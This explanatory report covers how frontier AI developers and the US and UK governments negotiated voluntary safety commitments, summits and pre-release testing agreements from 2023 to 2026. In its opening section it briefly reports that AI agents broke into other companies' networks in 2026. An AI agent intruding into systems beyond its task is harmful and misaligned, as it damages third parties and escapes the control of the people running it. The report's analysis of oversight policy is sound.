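# How AI companies and the US and UK governments work together on AI safety

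## Who takes part in these talks, and why?

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have dealt directly with the US and UK governments over the dangers of those systems. Their chief executives have met presidents and prime ministers and signed public promises. Several companies have also let government scientists examine new models before release, which is known as pre-deployment testing. Most of the dangers they discuss concern security. Officials worry that a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. In 2026 they also had to deal with AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) that had broken into other companies' networks.

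Very little of this cooperation is based on law. Most of it consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises companies make to governments without being legally bound to keep them. Defenders value the speed of this approach and the access it gives to officials. Critics think it lets companies shape or delay the rules that should bind them.

### The companies

Six developers matter most because they make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude. Google makes Gemini, largely through its London-based laboratory, Google DeepMind. The other three are Meta (the owner of Facebook), Microsoft, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Nvidia usually takes part too, because it supplies the chips on which most of these developers train their models.

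The participants change from one event to the next. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, although his company had agreed in May to government testing of its models.

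Musk signed in September for "XAI". When officials met the signatories again on 3 December, the White House counted SpaceX among them and did not mention xAI, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Tesla Mag's *Accord sur la superintelligence* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced in February 2026 that it was buying xAI, now called SpaceXAI. The two lists therefore cover the same six parties.

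### The governments and their testing institutes

The White House leads in Washington, though the people in charge have changed. David Sacks, the first "AI czar" of Trump's second term, left in March 2026. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reported in May that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken over the main role in AI policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that in October Trump announced an interagency group on AI by that name and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating federal work on the technology. Congress has a smaller part in the talks, though only Congress could turn promises like the accord into a federal statute. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the September lunch.

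In the UK, the prime minister's office has convened the largest meetings, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) handles the ongoing work.

Each government also has a testing institute. Both date from the first week of November 2023, when the UK held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The US Department of Commerce announced the American institute while Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, was at the summit. The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, according to *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Britain launched its own AI Safety Institute a day later. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it did so by making permanent its Frontier AI Taskforce, which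 had spent four months building a team to evaluate models, and it kept Ian Hogarth as chair.

Both governments later dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the British body would become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better fitted its work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The American change was more sharply political. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

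CAISI changed its name again in the autumn of 2026. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and by 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration uses the term for AI in general, though elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a system that surpasses human ability. The centre's duties hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list of duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

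Control of the centre may matter more than its name. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In the article, a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

### Why governments need the companies

In a speech at Bletchley, quoted in Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*, Raimondo said, "We can’t do it alone, the private sector must step up."

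The main difficulty for governments is getting access to the models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an "open-weight" model, so a government can test one as soon as it is released. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way after the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. The strongest American models are mostly closed. A government can use them as a paying customer, but only once they launch and with the developer's safeguards switched on.

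The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A government that tested only open models would therefore learn of a dangerous hacking skill months after customers had it, and even longer after the developer, who could have seen it during training.

Anthropic's Mythos model shows how far officials can depend on a developer. Anthropic announced Mythos in the spring of 2026 but gave it to a group of American companies instead of releasing it to the public, because it was so good at finding critical flaws in software. Officials who wanted to check this ability had to ask Anthropic for the model, and Anthropic also controlled access to its internal test results. ABC Color suggests, with some hedging, that Mythos helped move the Trump administration from a hands-off policy towards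 testing, which is plausible.

Governments are also short of people. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, including senior recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it attracts them despite paying less than the private sector.

### What the companies may gain

Companies seldom give a full account of their reasons, so some of what follows is inference from what they do and what they get.

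Critics most often say that companies gain influence over the rules. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, and lawmakers might later write the accord's measures into law, Hindustan Times reports. Companies that help draft the standards would then have an early influence on the law. Even small changes in wording can matter a good deal to a developer. Drafts of an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 had called for 90 days of government access to new models before release, but the final text encourages developers to give 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A White House spokesperson described the result as "collaborating with industry" in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Critics call the risk regulatory capture, which means that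 an industry comes to shape the rules or regulators that should oversee it.

Executives themselves cite public trust as a motive. At the accord's signing, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that Americans are growing warier of AI. If so, he had reason to stress it.

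Government business is hard to separate from safety because the same companies, and often the same officials, deal with both. When Kyle renamed the UK institute, he also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported that his department wanted more such agreements to support economic growth. In Washington, representatives of 24 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia, met officials in December 2025 about Trump's plan to bring AI into federal science. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) describes a meeting about adopting AI, with no safety agreement under discussion. A developer with federal customers has a reason to stay on good terms with the government, though none of this proves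 that companies cooperate on testing to win contracts.

Companies may also take part for two other benefits, though there is less evidence that these motivate them. The first is information about security. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models, and a developer who learns of a flaw before launch can fix it. CAISI also works with the intelligence agencies and studies foreign models for backdoors, and American companies would like to know what it finds. The second benefit is protection from less careful rivals. Free Press Journal notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have pushed for government guardrails. A company that delays a launch for safety work loses ground to one that does not, and a common rule would remove that disadvantage. Such a rule would also burden smaller competitors, so asking for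 one can be both prudent and self-serving.

### Forms of engagement, from a meeting to a law

SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that the White House met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other firms on 4 August 2026 to discuss a framework for reviewing frontier models before launch, and had no plan to publish the details. A private meeting like this does not commit anyone to anything. A company can leave without penalty, but it loses information. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* observed that firms that did not attend might have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they had not read.

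Summits are more visible because governments announce the guests and publish statements, so a company that stays away risks some embarrassment. Ministers also answer for the results at home. A week after Bletchley, the British government reported to both Houses, as UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records. During the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* set out plans for a global network of safety institutes.

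When a company signs a promise, others can at least check its conduct against the text. The first large set of these promises dates from July 2023, when leading American companies announced safety commitments at the White House with President Biden. Trump published the 2026 accord on his social network, so anyone can read it. Compliance is harder for outsiders to check, because the auditors report to a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It sets no clear consequences for a company that fails to comply, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

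Testing agreements go further, since a company gives something valuable, early access to its product. Some are memoranda of understanding, which are signed statements of how two parties intend to cooperate and normally have no legal force. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the US institute in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026) overstates the May agreements by listing them under "testing requirement", since NIST describes the centre's agreements with developers as voluntary. Outsiders see the announcement and any results the parties choose to release. If a developer withdraws, the institute loses early access to the models and has no power to demand it back.

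Standards work is slower and involves far more organisations. NIST set up a consortium in February 2024 to develop guidelines for measuring AI. It had about 200 members at first and later more than 280, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) describes its six task groups, one of them on chemical and biological security. Any organisation with relevant expertise, data or models can apply. The work is harder to follow from outside. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had not published records of the group's meetings or accomplishments. The guidelines are also voluntary, and a member that quits loses only its say in them. They are still closer to law, because a contract or statute can later adopt them and make them binding, even on companies that quit.

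Only law binds a company against its will. Its text is public, courts can enforce it, and a company can escape it only by leaving the market. An executive order is weaker. The president can use one to direct federal agencies, but in June Trump only encouraged developers to share their models. In March 2026 his administration asked Congress for legislation on AI. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists requests that include child protection, the local effects of data centres and the prevention of censorship.

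### Main events, July 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | US companies announce voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit; both governments announce AI safety institutes |
| February 2024 | NIST creates its AI safety consortium |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US institute |
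| 14 February 2025 | UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | US institute becomes CAISI |
| 5 May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with CAISI |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the order on early access to models |
| 4 August 2026 | White House discusses its review framework with companies |
| 24 September 2026 | Politico reports a White House request to withhold new models from UK AISI |
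| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| 3 December 2026 | Accord signatories accept their first dates |

### Why Britain's position is weaker

The US government has more leverage in these talks than the UK government because the main developers are American companies or belong to one, as Google DeepMind does. The US can regulate them, buy from them or restrict what they share abroad. The UK can regulate what they sell there, but UK AISI currently has no legal power to make a company share a model and would need an Act of Parliament to get it. Without that power, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, the institute relies on the developers' goodwill.

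UK AISI's access to new models depends on Washington as well as on the companies. The institute's website tells prospective recruits that they will have "priority access to top models". In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Washington then reversed its position, and the institute got its access back after 17 days. A British law could require a company to share its models, but it could not stop the US government from telling that company to wait.

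## What did companies promise between 2023 and early 2026?

### Two meetings in May 2023

On 4 May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden dropped in and told them, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger," as AP's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (2023) reported.

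According to the White House (2023), officials at the meeting wanted the companies to be more open about their systems. They also wanted reliable ways to check that a system was safe and worked as claimed, and they wanted the systems protected from attackers. The executives agreed that safeguards needed more work, but promised only to keep talking.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, held a similar meeting in Downing Street on 24 May with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All four signed a joint statement, UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The risks they discussed ranged from disinformation to "existential threats", meaning threats to humanity's survival, which the White House account did not mention. The executives also agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million of initial funding. It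 later became the Frontier AI Taskforce, so the AI Safety Institute's relations with these three companies began before the institute existed. In June Sunak announced that the three would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research.

The government and AI companies discussed growth from the start. Two days after the Downing Street meeting, Sunak met Pichai in Darlington. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023), they discussed opportunities for growth and Britain's ambitions in science.

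### The eight White House commitments

The first detailed promises came on 21 July 2023, eleven weeks after Harris's meeting. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the companies that made them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight commitments.

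"Red-teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to find out what harm it can do. "Model weights" are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Commitment | What the companies undertook | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models | Test every major new model, with help from independent experts, for weapons risks (biological, chemical and radiological), hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias | Whether the company reports such tests, but not how hard the testers tried |
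| 2. Share information | Set up or join a forum for common safety standards and for warnings about new dangers | Whether the company belongs to a forum |
| 3. Protect model weights | Restrict access to staff who need it, watch for insider threats and store the weights securely | Very little, unless the weights leak |
| 4. Reward people who find flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add AI systems to an existing bounty scheme | Whether a scheme exists and covers the model |
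| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images | Build in a watermark or a record of origin, and offer a tool that detects it | Whether files carry the mark and the tool works |
| 6. Report on models | Publish safety tests, limitations and effects on fairness for each significant new model | Whether a report appears and covers these subjects |
| 7. Research societal risks | Give priority to work on bias, privacy and the protection of children | Hardly anything, since the text sets no amount or date |
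| 8. Apply AI to social problems | Support work on climate change, cancer and cyber defence, and help train students and workers | Hardly anything, for the same reason |

The fourth, fifth and sixth promises are the easiest to check, because each calls for something the public can see. The sixth is the most useful of the three, because anyone can notice when a company releases an important model without a report. However, companies need to publish tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as they judge it responsible. That exception is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous, but it also makes it hard for readers to tell whether a company left out results for safety or to avoid embarrassment.

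The watermark promise is weaker than it looks, because it covers only systems that a company introduces after developing a watermark and sets no deadline for developing one. A company that never finished its watermark would therefore defeat the purpose of the promise, but perhaps not technically break it. The promise also excludes written text and the default voices of AI assistants.

The seven companies also limited every promise about particular models to those "overall more powerful" than the best then available, such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. The promises on testing and reporting therefore covered no model in use in July 2023. For later models, the wording is ambiguous. If the threshold stays at its July 2023 level, almost every flagship model released since then must meet the commitments. If it rises with each release, a company need not publish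 a report on a new model that is less powerful than a rival's. The list of named models makes the first reading more natural, but the companies did not say who would settle a dispute or how to measure whether one model is more powerful overall than another.

None of the eight commitments requires a company to hold back a model that does badly in its tests. A company could find a serious danger, describe it in a report and release the model anyway without breaking any of them.

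Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple joined on 26 July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies, which did not include Musk's xAI.

In July 2023 the Biden administration called these promises a first step towards binding obligations, and that September it called them "an important bridge to government action". The companies likewise intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

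### Biden's executive order and its revocation

Part of that government action came on 30 October 2023, when Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described the order as building on work that had led to the commitments. The order turned one part of the promises, telling the government about powerful models, into a duty, but it did not require companies to run bounty schemes or watermark their images. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) therefore overstated the order's effect when it reported that the order "codifies" the commitments.

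The duty is in section 4.2 of the order, which the Federal Register (2023) printed in full. Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly, powerful general-purpose models that could also endanger national security. A company had to report three kinds of information:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that training from attack
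- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

Until officials settled on a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Anyone who owned a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. A threshold based on computing power is more practical than the wording of July 2023 because a company can calculate in advance whether its model will cross it.

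Biden drew his authority from the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. Trump had used the same law during the Covid-19 pandemic to control exports of medical goods. Fortune (2023) noted that the companies were now required to share information, as they had volunteered to do in July.

Section 4.2 of the order let the government demand test results but did not give it the power to block a release. The section also did not clearly require companies to run tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on subjects such as biological weapons and software vulnerabilities. The order therefore depended on the first White House commitment, a voluntary promise that gave companies a reason to run those tests.

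The voluntary commitments and the executive order were both in effect for a little over a year. When Apple signed, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) claimed that federal agencies had met every deadline in the order so far. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to make the reporting regular. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have brought AI developers under the rules the bureau already uses to survey defence-related industries.

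That proposal lost its legal basis four months later, when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, published as the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Work done under the old order therefore did not all lapse at once. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) left open how much would survive.

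Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended the compulsory part of the arrangement, but the companies' voluntary promises of 2023 remained on paper. The companies had made the first of these three months before Biden's order, and the promises were meant to last until regulation replaced them, which Trump had just made less likely. Not all of them suited the new administration. Trump's order called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", while the seventh commitment promised research on avoiding bias and discrimination. A company could read the two as compatible, but the government would no longer remind it of the seventh commitment.

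### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Sunak opened his AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two days after Biden signed the order. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said the aim was to seize the technology's opportunities "while giving people the peace of mind that we will keep them safe". The summit produced a declaration by states, a set of company policies and a statement on testing. Different parties backed each of the three, though people often confuse them.

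Twenty-eight countries, including the US, the UK and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union, but no companies did. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and agreed to study the risks together. They also wrote that developers bear a particularly strong responsibility for the safety of such systems, but the declaration gave governments no means of enforcing this.

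Before the summit, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. It suggested nine subjects, most of which overlapped with the White House commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that replied. Each company described what it was doing or planned to do in its own words and at whatever length it liked, so the documents are more like answers to a questionnaire than a common pledge.

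One of the nine subjects, which the government called "responsible capability scaling", went beyond anything in the July commitments. A company would decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, test for them as it trained larger models, and have stronger protections ready before a model acquired them. Anthropic had published a policy of this kind in September 2023. The same idea became the core of the promises companies made in Seoul in May 2024.

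Only the testing statement involved both governments and companies. On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments, without China, and the heads of several AI companies. They agreed that governments should take part in testing the next generation of models before and after release. Sunak published the result as a chair's statement, which is a host's summary of what a session concluded, not a signed contract.

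The statement also lacked detail. Before a government can test a model, it and the developer have to agree on which models count, how many days the testers get, whether the developer will switch off the safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do without them, and what happens if the testers find something alarming. The parties at Bletchley left all of this to later talks between the new institutes and each developer. By late April 2024, three of four major developers that had agreed to open their models to testing had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

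At the time, the summit counted as a success for Sunak. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* (2023) noted that he had secured some concrete announcements, which were not guaranteed beforehand, amid the "warm words" of the declaration. That verdict seems fair, because getting rival companies and a dozen or so governments to accept the principle of testing before release was new, even though they had not agreed the terms.

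### Seoul, May 2024

The UK and South Korea hosted the next summit together, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day they announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most demanding set of promises that companies made to governments in this period. Sixteen companies signed at the start. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and the list:

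- from the US, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- from elsewhere, Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu.ai (China, now known as Z.ai).

The British government had added more names by 7 February 2025, as UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records.

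The opening paragraphs of the Seoul commitments list all eight White House commitments as current best practice, in the same order and often in the same words. Seven of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul, including xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, had never signed the White House version. So promises that the White House had negotiated with seven American firms reached developers in Europe, Asia and the Gulf.

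What Seoul added was the safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Each signatory promised to publish one before the next summit, in France, which gave it about nine months. The text contains eight numbered clauses on what the company should do:

- Clauses I to III ask it to assess the risks of a model throughout its life, set thresholds for risks it would regard as intolerable, and explain how it will keep risks below them.
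- Under clause IV it must say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, where no safeguard can bring the risk back down, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
- Clauses V and VI ask it to keep improving these methods and to give named people the responsibility and resources to apply them.
- Clauses VII and VIII ask it to be open about how it carries all this out, and to explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics play in checking it.

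Meeting a single clause can involve a lot of work. In Clause II, on thresholds, the signatories agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company worried that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon therefore can't just say that it "takes biological risk seriously"; it needs something closer to a measurement. It might decide that the risk becomes intolerable if people with only basic training in biology can plan the main steps of producing a dangerous pathogen much more often with the model than with an ordinary internet search.

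The company must then run that comparison, or a simpler substitute test, and repeat it as the model improves, because clause II also asks companies to monitor how close they are to the threshold. The company must also explain how it chose the threshold and describe specific situations in which the risk would be intolerable. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate". The threshold should also fit any international agreements that its home government has joined. For an American or British company assessing a biological risk, these would include the Biological Weapons Convention.

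In this example, a model that shows dangerous ability in testing can still be brought below the threshold, because clause II concerns risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The company could train the model to refuse requests that draw on this ability, screen its users, and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under clause IV it may then go ahead. A government tester might disagree, but the text leaves the assessment to the company.

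The main weakness of the Seoul commitments is that each company sets its own thresholds, chooses its own tests and judges the results. A company may change its approach later if it says so publicly and gives reasons. It can withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, though it should still share more with its home government where appropriate. There is no penalty for missing the deadline or crossing a threshold.

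Still, the promise not to release improved on the White House commitments, which a company could have kept while selling a model it knew to be dangerous. A published threshold also gives employees, journalists and governments a specific standard to hold the company to. Letting companies write the first versions was defensible because in 2024 nobody, inside government or out, had an agreed way to measure these risks. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would press for mandatory ones, the department said the agreements "speak for themselves".

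The governments at Seoul signed separate documents. Ten countries, including the US and UK, and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration, a general text on international cooperation (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The next day, 27 nations agreed to a ministerial statement. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they planned to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, such as when a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

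Shared thresholds would have dealt with the weakness described above. If governments had agreed on a threshold for biological weapons, a company could no longer have set its own to suit its next model. But governments had promised only to work on shared thresholds, while companies had promised to publish their own by a fixed date, so the companies' thresholds were always likely to come first.

### Paris, February 2025

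France held its AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. The summit's title no longer included the word "safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that covered access, jobs, energy use and international governance. The declaration did not set the shared risk thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

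The US and UK both refused to sign the declaration, for different reasons. The US found it too inclined towards regulation. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and he warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance in practice and did too little on national security.

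Companies signed no new safety commitments at the Paris summit comparable to those they made in Seoul. The summit was the deadline for publishing the safety frameworks they had already promised, and some signatories missed it. Much of the public attention went to investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France, most of it from private investors. Amodei, whose company had the most to gain from a common standard close to its own policy, called the summit a missed opportunity.

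Within four months of the summit, both governments had also removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, describes an apparent shift in US policy from AI safety to AI security. It gives building human values into AI systems as an example of safety, and protecting those systems from cyberattack as an example of security.

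Biological weapons and hacking were already at the top of the testing list in July 2023, and Biden's order had required companies to report how they guarded their model weights. Both governments kept those concerns under a new name, but gave less attention to the other subjects that "safety" had covered in 2023, such as bias, discrimination and the broader effects of AI on society. In 2023 officials had asked companies to show restraint. By 2025 they were also asking them to invest, which gave ministers less reason to challenge a company over a missing safety report if they hoped it would build a data centre in their country.

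### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, took the change of emphasis further. Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended, along with delegates from more than a hundred countries, according to Krishnan (2026), in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*. Safety had been a core theme at Bletchley but was not one in New Delhi, according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group. The governments' declaration sets out voluntary principles for developing AI and sharing its benefits. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) reports that more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it.

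Companies made new promises in New Delhi, which they had not done in Paris. On 19 February the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants, along with four Indian developers: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. It does not list xAI.

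Companies made two voluntary commitments. Under the first, they will work together to produce evidence on how people use AI, so that governments can base policy on it, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Employment is one of the subjects Vaishnaw had in mind, as Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) reported. This evidence could be valuable because developers have records of what their customers do with AI, while a labour ministry otherwise has to rely on surveys.

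The second commitment is to strengthen the testing of AI systems across languages and in particular uses. In Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026), Vaishnaw called this especially important for the "Global South", the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The leading models often handle these countries' languages less well than English.

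Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the two promises "safety commitments", which is a loose use of the term. As Vaishnaw and the press described them, neither deals with dangerous capabilities or with the conditions for releasing a model. Testing in more languages can improve safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developers tested less. But Vaishnaw explained the testing promise mainly as a way to make AI work well for more people.

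Business deals took up much of the week. Nolan (2026), in *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit*, reported that the investment firm Blackstone and the chipmaker AMD were backing new computing capacity in India, while OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to surging demand there. Fortune put the total boost at $200 billion. On the sidelines, India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance that already included the UK and aimed to secure semiconductor supplies and counter Chinese work on AI. By then, "security" in these talks could mean access to chips as well as protection from dangerous models.

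The Seoul commitments have no end date, so companies that signed in both Seoul and New Delhi were still committed to keeping dangerous models off the market. The two New Delhi commitments added new things to measure but did not strengthen that earlier promise. A company could keep both New Delhi commitments and still release a model that had crossed the company's own threshold for intolerable risk.

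## How do government institutes test companies' models?

At Bletchley Park, governments and companies accepted that models would be tested before release. They worked out the terms later, in separate agreements between individual institutes and developers. Outsiders learn about the tests mainly from the institutes' announcements and the reports that developers publish with new models.

### The agreements

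The British and American institutes first reached an agreement with each other. On 2 April 2024, AISI announced that they would test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. The British institute had already begun testing unreleased models by February.

By May 2026, when NIST published *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the US institute, CAISI, had agreements with every main developer except Meta. The agreements allow CAISI to examine a model before and after release, do research with the developer and run tests in classified facilities. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST did not explain which terms had changed.

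In Britain, ministers have often put safety and growth into the same deal. The table separates them.

| Date | Parties | Safety and testing | Growth and public services |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | UK and US institutes | Joint tests, shared research and model access, staff exchanges | None |
| August 2024 | US institute with OpenAI and with Anthropic | Testing and research | None announced |
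| February 2025 | UK government with Anthropic | Continued work with UK AISI on security risks | Use of AI in public services |
| July 2025 | UK government with OpenAI | Exchange of technical information with UK AISI | Use of AI in public services, investment in data centres |
| December 2025 | UK government and UK AISI with Google DeepMind | A research memorandum with UK AISI | A wider government memorandum on science and public services |
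| 5 May 2026 | US institute with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Tests before and after release, research, classified testing | None announced |
| 5 May 2026 | UK AISI with Microsoft | Tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, research on society's resilience | None announced |

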